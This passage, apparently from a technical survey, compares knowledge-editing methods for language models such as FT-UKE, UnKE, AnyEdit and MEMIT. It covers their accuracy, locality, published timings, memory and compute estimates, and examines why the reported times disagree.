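Xiong and colleagues call the resulting method FT-UKE. It trains the down-projection matrix of one middle layer, which has about 59 million weights in Llama3-8B. Training runs for 25 gradient steps at a learning rate of 0.0005, with the chat template and a loss on every answer token. FT-UKE doesn't need Wikipedia statistics or a target vector.

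A single step of plain gradient descent shows how this differs from the other editors. It changes the matrix by

$$\Delta W = -\eta \sum_{t} g_t\,k_t^{\top}$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $k_t$ is the key at token $t$, and $g_t$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the matrix's output at that token. Each term is a column times a row, like ROME's update. ROME adds one such term for the whole edit, while a fine-tuning step can add one for each token of the question and answer.

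Fine-tuning also runs the model again after every change and computes the loss on the text itself, so later steps can correct remaining errors. ROME, MEMIT and UnKE instead change the weights to produce a target vector, without checking whether the edited model can recite the text. This difference probably explains why editing one matrix is enough for FT-UKE, though Xiong and colleagues didn't test that explanation.

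### Results against UnKE and AnyEdit*

These are the results for Llama3-8B on UnKEBench. Xiong and colleagues use the name AnyEdit for AnyEdit*, the version that trains a whole layer. AdaLoRA-UKE is their best AdaLoRA setup.

| Editor | Similarity, original / reworded question | ROUGE-L, original / reworded question | Unrelated questions, similarity / ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| UnKE | 98.35 / 93.66 | 93.3 / 79.3 | 82.3 / 53.9 |
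| AnyEdit* | 99.79 / 91.87 | 99.5 / 77.6 | 86.2 / 60.2 |
| AdaLoRA-UKE | 98.57 / 91.57 | 93.9 / 71.9 | 85.8 / 56.3 |
| FT-UKE | 99.95 / 99.05 | 99.97 / 97.1 | 81.1 / 50.0 |

FT-UKE and AnyEdit* are practically tied on the original questions. On reworded questions, FT-UKE leads by about 7 points in similarity and 19 in ROUGE-L. Jiang and colleagues published a higher ROUGE-L score for AnyEdit* than this rerun produced, and against that score FT-UKE's lead is 11 points.

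On Qwen2.5-7B, FT-UKE scored 97.0 for ROUGE-L on reworded questions. AnyEdit* scored 51.3 when rerun, almost the same as in the rerun by Su and colleagues. FT-UKE's score is also higher than the 82.6 that Jiang and colleagues originally reported.

The harder rewordings in CounterFact are still a problem. FT-UKE does much better on them than AnyEdit*, with a ROUGE-L of 65.5 against 43.3 on Llama3-8B and 71.1 against 31.9 on Qwen2.5-7B, but many of its answers must still differ substantially from the target text.

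Xiong and colleagues chose their settings using Llama3-8B and CounterFact, then reported final results on the same data. AnyEdit* ran with its published settings, so the comparison on CounterFact gives FT-UKE an advantage. That advantage can't explain FT-UKE's results on UnKEBench or with Qwen2.5-7B, because the tests of the four choices used neither.

### The effect on unrelated answers

MMLU scores differ little between the editors in Xiong and colleagues' UnKEBench results. The unedited Llama3-8B answered 64.18 per cent of the MMLU questions correctly, and it scored between 62.56 and 63.98 per cent after editing with each of the seven editors. With 1,000 edits and about five questions per edit, sampling error alone is around 0.7 points. An edit can also change how the model explains something without changing which multiple-choice answer it picks.

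Xiong and colleagues therefore built two new test sets, UnKEBench-Loc and AKEW-Loc (CF). Each edit comes with three unrelated items, for a total of 5,925:

- **A related passage.** They split Wikipedia into about 21 million passages of roughly 100 words and trained a search model to find one close to the edited question. They excluded passages that shared an entity and relation with the new text.
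- **A random passage.** This also comes from Wikipedia, but from outside the 100 closest matches.
- **A short fact.** These come from KnowEdit, a collection of structured facts, and are about eight words long.

On UnKEBench, FT-UKE's answers score 81.1 for similarity to the unedited model's answers, while AnyEdit*'s score 86.2. With Qwen2.5-7B, AnyEdit* also preserves the original answers better on both test sets, by more than 5 points on each. FT-UKE is ahead only with Llama3-8B on CounterFact, by 80.4 to 79.2.

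The two kinds of test can give opposite rankings. On UnKEBench, AnyEdit* has the highest similarity score for unrelated answers but the lowest MMLU accuracy. The new tests separate the editors more clearly, but they penalise any change in wording, even when the answer is still correct, so they measure how much the model has changed and only partly measure harm.

Xiong and colleagues also ran larger exams after each of ten edits. The average score across MMLU, OpenBookQA (school science questions) and XNLI (whether one sentence follows from another) was 45.1 before editing, 45.2 after FT-UKE, 43.6 after AnyEdit* and 43.0 after UnKE. Ten edits are too few to rank the methods reliably, but there is no sign here that FT-UKE's lower locality score means a loss of general ability.

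The damage from fine-tuning may be greatest on neighbouring topics. In a breakdown for Llama3-8B on UnKEBench, fine-tuning scored 72.2 on related passages and 83.1 on short facts, while AnyEdit* scored 83.4 and 89.1. Xiong and colleagues label the fine-tuning row "FT-M", and its three scores average 77.6 instead of FT-UKE's 81.1, so it may come from a different run. If the breakdown is accurate, fine-tuning harms locality more than the main results suggest.

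Some of this harm to unrelated answers may be hard to avoid. For an edit to work on reworded questions, it has to affect prompts that weren't used to make the edit, and some of those will be about something else. AdaLoRA-UKE fits this pattern. On CounterFact with Llama3-8B, it has the best ROUGE-L of the editors tested on reworded questions (75.2) and the worst on unrelated ones (36.6).

Xiong and colleagues' overall score averages edit success, generalisation and locality, which partly hides this trade-off. An unedited model scores 75.3 for overall similarity on UnKEBench because its locality is perfect by definition. FT-UKE scores 93.4 and AnyEdit* scores 92.6, so a user who cares more about preserving unrelated answers than about handling reworded questions could reasonably prefer AnyEdit*.

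### LoRA and AdaLoRA

LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, keeps the original matrix $W$ frozen and trains two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, whose product is added to it:

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

The rank $r$ is the number of columns in $B$ and rows in $A$, and $\alpha$ scales the change. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million weights, but with $r = 8$, LoRA trains 65,536 numbers for it. After training, the product can be added to $W$ permanently, so answering later questions takes no extra time. AdaLoRA works similarly but gives more of its limited parameters to the matrices that seem to matter most.

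AdaLoRA-UKE trains rank-8 add-ons for all four attention matrices in every layer. Xiong and colleagues label its loss in one table as covering only the final token, but they describe it in the text as covering the whole answer. Only the description in the text fits the method's near-perfect recitation.

Unlike direct fine-tuning, AdaLoRA benefits from training every layer. On CounterFact with Llama3-8B, applying AdaLoRA to one layer gave a ROUGE-L of 99.2 on original questions but only 23.4 on reworded ones. Applying it to all layers raised the score on reworded questions to 75.2. The low rank probably helps by limiting how much each layer can change.

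Its results are less consistent than FT-UKE's. It does better on CounterFact's reworded questions with Llama3-8B but worse with Qwen2.5-7B, and it does worse on UnKEBench with both models. It also deteriorates much faster when writing in many texts at once. Restricting the trainable weights too much can prevent an edit. Yang and colleagues found that RoseLoRA, a variant that changes only a sparse selection of weights, wrote in at most about 4 per cent of short facts.

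### Evidence from other researchers

Some of the best evidence for FT-UKE comes from Tian and colleagues, who developed a competing editor, AnyEdit++. In their tests on EditEverything, FT-UKE averaged a BLEU of 99.9 on Llama-3.1-8B and 99.5 on Qwen2.5-7B, while AnyEdit++ averaged 75.0 and 85.3. The gap was widest for poetry on Llama-3.1-8B, where FT-UKE scored 100 and AnyEdit++ about 50.

Tian and colleagues leave FT-UKE out of their main comparison but include it in a separate test of whether surprisal-based cuts can improve fine-tuning. The cuts raise its average by 0.05 points on each model. The researchers say that fine-tuning methods usually rely on fixed-length segments, but the FT-UKE recipe trains on the whole answer. They report no FT-UKE scores for reworded or unrelated questions, so their test is evidence only of its ability to recite.

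In *Model Editing by Standard Fine-Tuning* (2024), Gangadhar and Stratos had already got strong results on short facts by making two changes to fine-tuning. They trained on the probability of the answer given the question, and they added other facts to the training data to protect locality. However, they tested only the classification side of editing, not whether the model could generate the new text.

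Yang and colleagues identified a separate problem with making edits in series. Researchers usually train the model on one fact until it has learned it and then move on to the next, so later facts overwrite earlier ones. Going through the whole set repeatedly, as in ordinary training, raised FT-M's success on the 1,000 ZsRE facts from 75.3 to 99.7 per cent and AdaLoRA's from 3.8 to 90.5 per cent, but FT-L stayed at zero. This problem can't explain FT-L's failure on UnKEBench, where each model receives only one edit.

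They also tried fine-tuning 160 different places in Llama3-8B, with five choices of component in each of the 32 layers. Nearly all gave almost perfect edit success. Training early layers, roughly 3 to 8, gave the best results on reworded questions, while training single MLP matrices in later layers best preserved general abilities. They chose the down-projection in layer 22, far from the layers that MEMIT edits. Like Xiong and colleagues, they got poor results from training many layers at once. Xiong and colleagues compared one middle layer with all layers but didn't search for the best single layer, so FT-UKE might still improve with a different layer.

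Fine-tuning doesn't beat the specialised editors in every test. After 3,000 CounterFact edits to Llama3-8B, Yang and colleagues' fine-tuning method got 33.2 per cent of reworded prompts right, compared with 48.5 per cent for MEMIT and 39.9 per cent for AlphaEdit. These prompts put irrelevant text before the original question, and MEMIT and AlphaEdit both train with similar prefixes. Yang and colleagues report that fine-tuning overtakes both when it uses the same prefixes.

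A more basic objection is that computing the loss on all answer tokens in the same way makes a model overfit some more than others, according to *Mitigating Heterogeneous Token Overfitting in LLM Knowledge Editing* (2025). In a sentence about Sheffield, for example, the model may predict "of" almost perfectly after a few steps but need many more to learn the city's name, and those extra steps keep raising the probability of "of". The paper links this to poor portability, meaning that the model struggles to use the new fact in other contexts. It proposes a training target for each token that depends on how well the model already fits that token. FT-UKE's recitation scores can't rule out this problem, because an overfitted model would also recite the text perfectly.

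## How many seconds does an edit take, and why do published timings disagree?

Most editors take between 3 and 60 seconds to write a paragraph into a model of seven or eight billion parameters on one GPU. Fine-tuning a single layer is at the fast end, and AnyEdit takes about 21 seconds. Published times for MEMIT and UnKE disagree so much that either can appear faster. Some of the disagreement comes from which steps researchers timed, and some seems to come from their code.

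### The published times

Jiang and colleagues timed editors on UnKEBench, and so did Deng and colleagues. *FABLE* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) timed five existing editors and a new one on the same texts. Two other papers timed edits of short facts. *EtCon* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used 100 edits from the QAEdit dataset, and *Learning to Edit Knowledge via Instruction-based Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Fu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) used ten from ZsRE.

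The table gives seconds per edit. Deng and colleagues report total hours for the benchmark of 1,000 texts, so one hour in their results equals 3.6 seconds per text. Fu and colleagues report the time for ten edits, so the table shows a tenth of their published figures.

| Source and model | GPU and texts | What the clock included | Fine-tuning | ROME | MEMIT | AlphaEdit | UnKE | AnyEdit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
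| Jiang and colleagues, model not named | One A100, UnKEBench | Editing | – | – | 16.4 | 17.3 | 22.9 | 21.1 (AnyEdit*: 28.3) |
| Deng and colleagues, Llama2-7B-Chat | A800, UnKEBench | Editing, test answers and preparation | 50.4 (FT-L) | 75.6 | 99.9 | – | 37.8 | – |
| Wang and colleagues, Llama3-8B | One A100, UnKEBench | Not stated | 3.8 (FT-L) | 17.7 | 54.5 | – | 33.8 | 21.0 |
| Wang and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B | One A100, UnKEBench | Not stated | 2.9 (FT-L) | 72.4 | 55.0 | – | 33.3 | 22.8 |
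| Li and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B | GPU not stated, short facts | Editing | 0.6 (FT-M) | – | 7.8 | 7.4 | – | – |
| Fu and colleagues, Llama3-8B | A800s, short facts | Editing | 6.3 | 21.1 | 18.3 | 19.9 | – | – |

On the same UnKEBench texts, the times for MEMIT range from 16.4 to 99.9 seconds. Hardware can't account for that range, because the A800 is Nvidia's version of the A100 for the Chinese market. Its links between GPUs are slower, but that hardly matters when an edit runs on one GPU.

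### Why UnKE beats MEMIT in one paper and loses in another

In the test by Jiang and colleagues, UnKE took 6.5 seconds longer per text than MEMIT, as expected given that UnKE trains a layer for 50 gradient steps after its search. Deng and colleagues instead found UnKE faster, with the benchmark taking 10.5 hours for UnKE and 27.75 hours for MEMIT.

Those hours cover more than editing. After each edit, the model also answered the test questions, and the totals for ROME and MEMIT include collecting the Wikipedia statistics. (Deng and colleagues also list 38 hours for MEND, a trained editor, which includes its training.) The time per text is therefore

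$$\frac{T}{n} = \frac{P}{n} + E + G$$

where $G$ is the time that the model spends on test answers for one text, and the other symbols mean the same as in the earlier cost formula. The times from Jiang and colleagues are for the edit time, $E$, alone.

The Wikipedia statistics explain only part of the reversal. MEMIT needs them for five layers and ROME for one. MEMIT's whole run took 27.75 hours, so one layer's statistics took at most 5.55 hours if every layer takes equally long. That leaves at least 15.45 hours for ROME's editing and answering, which is longer than UnKE's whole run of 10.5 hours.

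A more realistic estimate assumes that ROME and MEMIT differ only by MEMIT's four extra layers. The 6.75-hour gap between them is then 1.7 hours per layer. Without the time spent computing statistics, both editors take 19.3 hours, still nearly twice UnKE's total. Both per-layer estimates are well below the 8 hours that *Efficient Knowledge Editing via Minimal Precomputation* gives for Llama2-7B, so the published precomputation times disagree too.

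The rest of the gap probably comes from the time spent answering test questions. FT-L needs no statistics and took only 25 gradient steps on one layer here, yet its total was 50.4 seconds per text. Wang and colleagues timed FT-L at 3.8 seconds on a slightly larger model, so most of the 50.4 seconds must have been spent answering questions. UnKE's total was only 37.8 seconds, including 75 gradient steps and all the answers, so the models edited with UnKE must have answered faster.

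Answer length would explain this, though that is a guess because Deng and colleagues published only combined totals. A model edited with UnKE usually recites its paragraph and stops. The models edited with ROME and MEMIT answered the question about Charles Strachey with long numbered lists, and a model damaged by FT-L may keep writing until it reaches the length limit. The model answers several questions after each edit, and at 30 tokens per second, for example, a 100-token answer takes about 3 seconds and a 500-token answer about 17. If the guess is right, UnKE's lead comes partly from its accuracy, and the totals are a poor guide to how long the edit itself takes.

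### AnyEdit should not be faster than MEMIT

Wang and colleagues also found that UnKE was faster than MEMIT, at 33.8 seconds against 54.5 on Llama3-8B. More strangely, they found that AnyEdit was faster than both, at 21.0 seconds. AnyEdit runs several searches where MEMIT runs one, and then applies the same formula, so it should take longer than MEMIT. If Wang and colleagues used the version that trains a whole layer, it should take longer than UnKE.

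Jiang and colleagues got almost the same time for AnyEdit, 21.1 seconds, which suggests that the other two figures are the problem. One-off preparation probably doesn't explain MEMIT's figure, because MEMIT was also slow on the two sets of AKEW paragraphs, at 46.4 and 39.3 seconds.

ROME took 17.7 seconds on Llama3-8B but 72.4 on Qwen2.5-7B, a slightly smaller model. Qwen2.5-7B's longer keys make the statistics matrix slower to invert, but that doesn't seem to fully explain the gap, because MEMIT inverts a matrix of the same size in each of five layers and took about 55 seconds on both models.

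All of these methods ran in EasyEdit with its default settings. Using one library makes the comparison more even, but the times still depend on how efficient each method's code is. I would not conclude much about the methods themselves when their times in a single table differ by less than about a factor of three.

### Where the time goes within one edit

Measurements of the time chunking adds are easier to trust, because Jiang and colleagues timed each editor with and without chunks in the same setup. Chunking increased editing time by 24.7 per cent on average across three editors and three sets of texts. On UnKEBench, it added 4.8 seconds each to MEMIT and AlphaEdit, and 5.4 to UnKE. The increases are similar, probably because all three editors use the same kind of search and chunking mainly adds more searches.

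These increases also give a rough idea of how long a search takes. A 120-token text needs three searches instead of one. If all searches take equally long, the two extra ones account for the 4.8-second increase, at 2.4 seconds each. The other 14 seconds of a MEMIT edit would then go to the weight update and overheads such as loading the statistics.

Searches took most of the time when MEMIT wrote 10,000 facts at once, but those facts shared one set of matrix inversions. The estimate of 2.4 seconds could also be too low, because a search may finish early when its chunk is short.

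### How much faster is fine-tuning?

For short facts, Li and colleagues measured 0.61 seconds per edit for FT-M, 7.39 for AlphaEdit and 7.78 for MEMIT. TPSFT, the editing stage of their own method, EtCon, took 6.01 seconds, not including EtCon's second stage, a separate round of training. Like FT-M, TPSFT is a form of fine-tuning, but it trains matrices in five layers, limits how far each token's probability can move, and uses target texts that include a chain of reasoning as well as the answer. It took about ten times as long as FT-M even though it makes at most six updates per edit.

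Fu and colleagues found a smaller speed advantage for fine-tuning, with MEMIT taking about three times as long. Their description of the fine-tuning baseline cites the LoRA paper, so they may have trained add-on matrices instead of using FT-M. That could explain some of the difference between 6.3 seconds and 0.61 seconds.

Their table gives no unit for the times, and its caption describes them as averages "for 10 edits". MEMIT's 183.24 is probably the number of seconds for all ten edits, since otherwise MEMIT would need three minutes to write in one short fact, far longer than in any of the other tests. Two of the totals are also wrong. ROME's edit and inference times add up to 212.32, not 213.32, and AlphaEdit's add up to 200.73, not 200.03.

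Editing time seems to grow more slowly than text length. MEMIT took 7.8 seconds for a short fact in one test and 16.4 seconds for a paragraph in another, although such paragraphs are often about ten times as long. The comparison is rough because the two tests may have used different hardware. Slow growth is plausible, though, because the matrix inversions take the same time whatever the text's length, and a GPU can process all the tokens of a known text in parallel.

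None of these times is for FT-UKE, the fine-tuning recipe that trains models to recite paragraphs almost perfectly. The most similar method timed is FT-L, which takes 3.8 seconds on Llama3-8B. FT-UKE probably takes somewhat longer, because it processes the whole answer at every step. It should still be much faster than AnyEdit, which can take three times as many gradient steps for a 120-token text.

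### An editor that takes nearly six minutes

Wang and colleagues' new editor, FABLE, took 356.7 seconds per text on Llama3-8B and 330.0 on Qwen2.5-7B. On Llama3-8B, it took more than ten times as long as UnKE and about 95 times as long as FT-L. At the Llama3-8B speeds, editing 1,000 texts into the model one at a time would take about 99 hours with FABLE, 9.4 hours with UnKE and one hour with FT-L.

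FABLE takes this long because it does much more work for each text. GPT-4o first writes short questions and answers about the individual facts, along with several rewordings of each question. FABLE then finds a target vector for each of these questions and trains layers 4, 5 and 6 to produce the vectors. Finally, it trains layer 7 on the whole paragraph, much as UnKE does. Wang and colleagues don't say whether their timing includes GPT-4o's step.

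The first stage makes the second one easier. On Llama3-8B, the search for the paragraph's target vector reached an average probability of 0.9 after about 10 steps, compared with about 15 without the first stage. But the five gradient steps saved would take a second or so at most, while the first stage seems to add hundreds of seconds.

A version of FABLE that needs less computation might work nearly as well. When Wang and colleagues trained only layer 4 in the first stage, the model's short answers contained 52.1 per cent of the key phrases, compared with 53.3 per cent when they trained three layers. They didn't time the one-layer version. They describe the time FABLE takes as a trade-off for more reliable edits with fewer side effects, and they name speed as something to improve.

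### Memory

The timing tables don't include memory use, but the sizes of the matrices give a reasonable idea of it. Llama3-8B itself takes about 16 gigabytes with 16-bit weights, or 32 with 32-bit weights. Training adds to this. Deng and colleagues use Adam, a common training algorithm that keeps two running averages for each trained weight, and the gradient takes a third number. MEMIT and AlphaEdit instead need room for their statistics. With 32-bit numbers, the additional memory for Llama3-8B comes to roughly this:

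| What the editor has to hold | Additional memory |
|---|---|
| Gradients and averages for one MLP matrix (FT-UKE) | 0.7 GB |
| Gradients and averages for one whole layer (UnKE) | 2.6 GB |
| Key statistics for five layers (MEMIT) | 4.1 GB |
| Key statistics and projections for five layers (AlphaEdit) | 8.2 GB |
| Gradients and averages for every weight in the model | 96 GB |

MEMIT and AlphaEdit change one layer at a time, so they can keep most of their matrices on disk and load each one when needed. This saves memory but slows the edit. All the editors also need memory for the intermediate results of each gradient step, and longer texts need more.

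Any of the single-layer or five-layer editors should therefore fit on the 80-gigabyte GPUs used in these tests, but ordinary training of the whole model would not, at least with 32-bit numbers.

### What a fair timing should state

To interpret a timing, a reader needs to know the model, the GPU, and how many GPUs each edit used. Jiang and colleagues give the GPU but don't name the model next to their times, while Li and colleagues name the model but not the GPU. The number format matters too, because these GPUs calculate much faster with 16-bit numbers than with 32-bit ones.

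Papers should report text length in tokens, since "one edit" can mean a two-word answer or a long solution to a math problem. If an editor works in chunks, readers also need the chunk size, which determines the number of searches.

Researchers usually publish the maximum number of gradient steps. The average number taken would be more useful, because many searches stop early. It would also help to report steps that search for a vector separately from steps that train weights, since the two take different amounts of time.

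Researchers should report precomputation time separately, in hours per model, along with the number of tokens in the sample. Dividing it among the edits relies on an unstated assumption about how many edits the model's owner will make. They should also state whether the time per edit includes loading saved statistics from disk.

Papers should also report the time spent generating test answers separately, along with the average answer length. Otherwise an editor can look slow because the damaged model produces long, rambling answers, or fast because the model stops after a few words.

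## Why do more reliable edits cost more compute, and must they?

The first editing methods that made models recite paragraphs accurately used more compute per edit than ROME or MEMIT. They searched for more target vectors, trained a whole layer, or processed extra texts to preserve the model's existing behaviour. Accurate recitation doesn't require this extra compute, though. By a rough count, FT-UKE needs about as many operations as ROME and fewer than half as many as UnKE, yet models edited with it recite paragraphs more accurately than models edited with either.

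### Counting the operations for one paragraph

Take a model with 8 billion parameters in 32 equal layers, a 20-token question and a 120-token answer. For each token, running the model forward takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Passing the error back takes about two more. Any weight in training needs another two, to compute its gradient. One gradient step therefore takes about

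$$F = T\,(4N + 2N_{\text{trained}})$$

operations, where $T$ is the number of tokens, $N$ the number of parameters in the model and $N_{\text{trained}}$ the number in training. With 140 tokens and all weights frozen, this comes to 4.48 trillion operations, so 25 steps take 112 trillion.

The published step counts for paragraph editing are 25 for ROME, MEMIT and FT-UKE; 25 plus 50 for UnKE; and 25 per chunk for AnyEdit. In the released code, the step count for a target-vector search is a maximum, so a search can stop earlier.

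The estimate also rests on these assumptions:

- The error passes back through all 32 layers. It really only has to reach the edited layer, which would save about 11 per cent for an edit at layer 7.
- Each search runs on one copy of the text, without random prefixes.
- AnyEdit uses three 40-token chunks, so its searches process 60, 100 and 140 tokens.
- UnKE trains layer 7 on the question and on 20 protective texts of 100 tokens each. It uses the same texts for all 50 steps and stores the layer's inputs, so the other layers don't have to run again.
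- MEMIT and AnyEdit solve a system of 14,336 equations in each of five layers. Solving $n$ equations takes about $\tfrac{2}{3}n^3$ operations.
- The count leaves out precomputation, loading data and attention's comparisons between tokens.

| Editor | Steps through the whole model (trillion operations) | Other work (trillion operations) | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 112 | Almost none | 112 |
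| FT-UKE | 112 | 0.4 for one matrix's gradients | 112 |
| MEMIT | 112 | 10 for the equations | 122 |
| AnyEdit | 240 | 10 for the equations | 250 |
| UnKE | 112 | 159 for training layer 7 | 271 |
| AnyEdit* | 240 | 165 for training layer 7 | 405 |

Two of the assumptions matter a lot. ROME's original recipe processes 20 prefixed copies of each prompt. With 20 copies of this text, its search would take at least 2,240 trillion operations. ROME would then use more compute than any other editor in the table, though it is one of the least accurate.

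UnKE's total depends on how often it draws new protective texts. If it drew a new set at every step, the first seven layers would have to process each set, raising the total to about 610 trillion. Jiang and colleagues describe sampling 20 texts for AnyEdit*, which sounds more like one set per edit.

### Operations compared with seconds

By this estimate, AnyEdit uses twice as much compute as MEMIT and takes three times as many gradient steps. But when Jiang and colleagues timed the two editors, AnyEdit took only 29 per cent longer.

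Fixed overheads explain most of this mismatch. AnyEdit's extra searches took 128 trillion operations and added 4.8 seconds, or about 27 trillion operations per second. At that speed, MEMIT's calculations would take 4.5 of its 16.4 seconds, leaving about 12 for everything else. The earlier estimate of 14 seconds was based on the assumption that every search takes the same time, whatever its length.

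The real figure is probably between these two. On every pass, the GPU has to read all the model's weights from memory, whether the text has 60 tokens or 140, so a short text leaves much of the GPU's capacity idle. Nvidia rates the A100 at 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, more than ten times the speed inferred here.

Jiang and colleagues don't break down the remaining time. MEMIT may spend some of it loading about 4 gigabytes of statistics and some solving its equations with 64-bit numbers, which GPUs handle more slowly.

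UnKE took 22.9 seconds, even though it has no such statistics to load. If it reuses its protective texts, its 271 trillion operations would take about 10 seconds at the same speed, leaving 13 seconds unexplained. If it draws new texts at every step, its 610 trillion operations would take about 23 seconds, which matches the measurement. The timing is compatible with either version.

### Why longer texts need more searches

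Most of AnyEdit's extra compute goes to processing the same text repeatedly. Each search runs the question and all the earlier chunks through the model again, so the compute grows faster than the length of the text.

The longest target in EditEverything has 458 tokens, or 12 chunks. One step of each search would process 3,338 tokens in total, about 11 times the 300 processed for the 120-token answer, although the text is less than four times as long.

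An editor could avoid most of this repetition by computing the hidden states before the current chunk once and storing them. Changing a hidden state affects only that token and the ones after it, so the earlier states stay the same throughout the search, and each step could run on the current chunk alone. The three searches for the 120-token answer would then each process 40 tokens per step, while a single search over the whole answer, with the same storage, would process 120. Chunking would add almost no operations, and the work would grow in proportion to the length of the text.

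Smaller chunks would still be slower in a more efficient implementation, possibly because they need more passes through the model. Three searches need up to 75 passes forward and back, and each pass reads the model's weights again. An editor that uses 20-token chunks needs six searches and up to 150 passes. Better use of the GPU could reduce the difference.

The saving would also be smaller for μKE because its early searches include the later chunks. With stored hidden states, its three searches would process 120, 80 and 40 tokens, twice AnyEdit's total.

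### Iteration is cheap, but protecting old behaviour isn't

UnKE trains layer 7 by gradient descent because no formula gives the best weights for a whole layer. Training one layer on a 20-token question for 50 steps takes about 1.5 trillion operations, just over 1 per cent of the number needed to search for the target vector.

The 20 protective texts account for about 157 trillion operations, or 58 per cent of UnKE's estimated total, because the layer has to process all 2,000 of their tokens at every step. When Deng and colleagues removed these texts, recitation got only slightly worse and answers to reworded questions improved. This computation therefore had little benefit that their tests could detect, although MMLU may not measure all of the protection.

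UnKE's other safeguard, the context term, adds almost no compute because the layer has to process the question's tokens anyway. Edits fail without it, so it matters far more to making them work than the safeguard that uses more compute.

MEMIT does the computation that protects the model's existing knowledge before the first edit. For an 8-billion-parameter model, one forward pass over the original recipe's 44 million tokens takes about 704,000 trillion operations, the same number as 5,800 MEMIT edits. UnKE processes protective texts for each edit, and would use that much compute on them after about 4,500 edits.

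MEMIT does not need most of that preparation. *Efficient Knowledge Editing via Minimal Precomputation* found that 0.3 per cent of the tokens or less is enough. At 0.3 per cent, the pass would take about 2,100 trillion operations, as many as 17 edits take. UnKE's approach would then use less total compute only for about the first 13 edits.

MEMIT could also avoid solving thousands of equations for every edit by storing the inverse of its statistics matrix. A standard identity from linear algebra would then let it account for three new keys by solving just three equations. This would save only about 10 trillion operations, but it might save a larger share of the time than of the operations if the GPU solves large systems slowly.

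### Does more compute make an edit more reliable?

More reliable edits sometimes take more compute. Adding chunks to MEMIT roughly doubles its estimated compute and triples its ROUGE-L score on UnKEBench. Reliability appears to rise steadily with compute if we compare only MEMIT, AnyEdit and AnyEdit*.

UnKE without its protective texts is an exception to that pattern. It needs about 114 trillion operations, almost the same as the 112 trillion estimated for ROME, but on Llama2-7B-Chat, Deng and colleagues measured a ROUGE-L of 97.2 for this version of UnKE and 45.1 for ROME. The two editors put their target vectors in different places and change the weights differently, and those choices evidently matter far more here than the amount of computation.

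FT-UKE is an even clearer exception. It takes 25 steps, compared with UnKE's 75, and does better on both original and reworded questions. One reliable counterexample is enough to show that accurate recitation doesn't require the methods that use more compute.

Extra compute also can't make up for a badly chosen objective. Xiong and colleagues trained the same matrix for the same 25 steps with two different losses, and only the loss on the whole answer worked. The two runs may have used different amounts of compute, because an editor that trains only at the last prompt token doesn't have to process the answer. It would then need just 16 trillion operations. Running it for 175 steps would use as much compute as FT-UKE but still wouldn't teach the model the order of the words.

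Training more weights can make the model's answers worse. Training the same matrix in all 32 layers would add about 13 trillion operations to FT-UKE's total, and when Xiong and colleagues tried this, it ruined the answers at the learning rate they used.

Results are more mixed on KnowEdit, which tests more than writing facts into a model. Deng and colleagues used it to compare UnKE with FT-M, a method they left out of their main test on paragraphs.

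| KnowEdit task | FT-M, edit success / locality | ROME, edit success / locality | UnKE, edit success / locality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent facts from Wikidata | 100.0 / 64.3 | 97.2 / 54.8 | 98.1 / 79.1 |
| ZsRE questions | 99.98 / 89.8 | 96.8 / 53.7 | 95.2 / 76.1 |
| Biographies (WikiBio) | 100.0 / 93.4 | 96.1 / 62.7 | 98.2 / 86.4 |
| Invented facts from Wikidata | 100.0 / 76.8 | 98.6 / 52.0 | 97.9 / 41.8 |
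| Changing expressed opinions (ConvSent) | 46.1 / 0.0 | 45.8 / 0.0 | 60.4 / 0.0 |
| Removing information (Sanitation) | 75.0 / 47.1 | 85.0 / 50.3 | 98.8 / 70.1 |

FT-M has higher edit success than UnKE on the four tasks that write facts or biographies into the model, and better locality on three of them. UnKE does much better at changing opinions and removing information. Those two kinds of edit require a different kind of change, so the results may reflect how well each method suits the task as well as how much it computes. Either way, simple fine-tuning may not be the best choice for every edit.

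Extra compute might also improve locality. On UnKEBench with Llama3-8B, AnyEdit* preserves unrelated answers better than FT-UKE and, by this estimate, uses 3.6 times as much compute. But the methods differ in many ways, so this comparison can't show that the extra compute is responsible.

A penalty that takes little compute may also improve FT-UKE's locality. An editor could store the keys that reach the trained matrix from 2,000 tokens of ordinary text, then penalise any change in the matrix's outputs for those keys. Over 25 steps, this would take about 12 trillion operations, plus one forward pass to collect the keys. Running all that text through the whole model at every step would take well over 1,000 trillion. Xiong and colleagues didn't test a penalty like this, so whether it would help is unknown.

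### The argument for a trade-off between stability and efficiency

Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, argue that there is a fundamental trade-off between stability and efficiency. They start from the fact that a model's hidden states vary a great deal in some directions and hardly at all in others. For each direction $k$, they compare the change caused by an edit with the usual variation across $n$ samples:

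$$R_k = \frac{\sqrt{n}\,|c_k|}{\sigma_k}$$

Here $c_k$ is the size of the change in that direction, and the singular value $\sigma_k$ measures how much the hidden states normally vary there. In layer 20 of Llama-3.1-8B, the singular values range from 537.5 down to about 0.000007. Relative to normal variation, a change of a given size is therefore about 75 million times larger in the direction where the hidden states vary least than in the one where they vary most. Ren and colleagues argue that even small edits can distort the model this way, and that the distortions build up over successive edits.

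This is a reason to limit what an edit changes, but it doesn't show that limiting the change takes more compute. The formula has no term for gradient steps or operations, so two edits that cause the same change have the same $R_k$ however much compute they take. A large relative change may also do little harm if the model hardly uses that direction. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem is about fragility and doesn't assume these directions carry meaning.

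Their evidence also differs between editors. Over a series of edits, larger relative changes went with lower reliability for MEMIT and ROME, with rank correlations of −0.96 and −0.86. For AlphaEdit the correlation was only −0.20, statistically indistinguishable from zero. AlphaEdit is also the most stable of the three over long series, even though its projection adds almost no compute to each edit. This suggests that a well-chosen constraint can improve stability with little extra compute.

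Their timing experiment shows a different trade-off, between the time to make an edit and the time to answer later questions. Methods that change the weights took longer to update but answered at the model's normal speed, while methods that store new knowledge as text were quick to update but slower to answer. The text-based method they tested was also more reliable than the methods that change the weights, so the more reliable edits took less time to make, which is the opposite of the usual pattern.

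### How many steps are enough?

The best way to test the link between compute and reliability would be to run each editor at several step counts and plot its scores against the operations used. Deng et al., Jiang et al. and Xiong et al. report no such curves, early-stopping experiments or comparisons at equal compute. Jiang et al. plot edit quality against chunk size, which affects the amount of computation, but don't give the time for each size.

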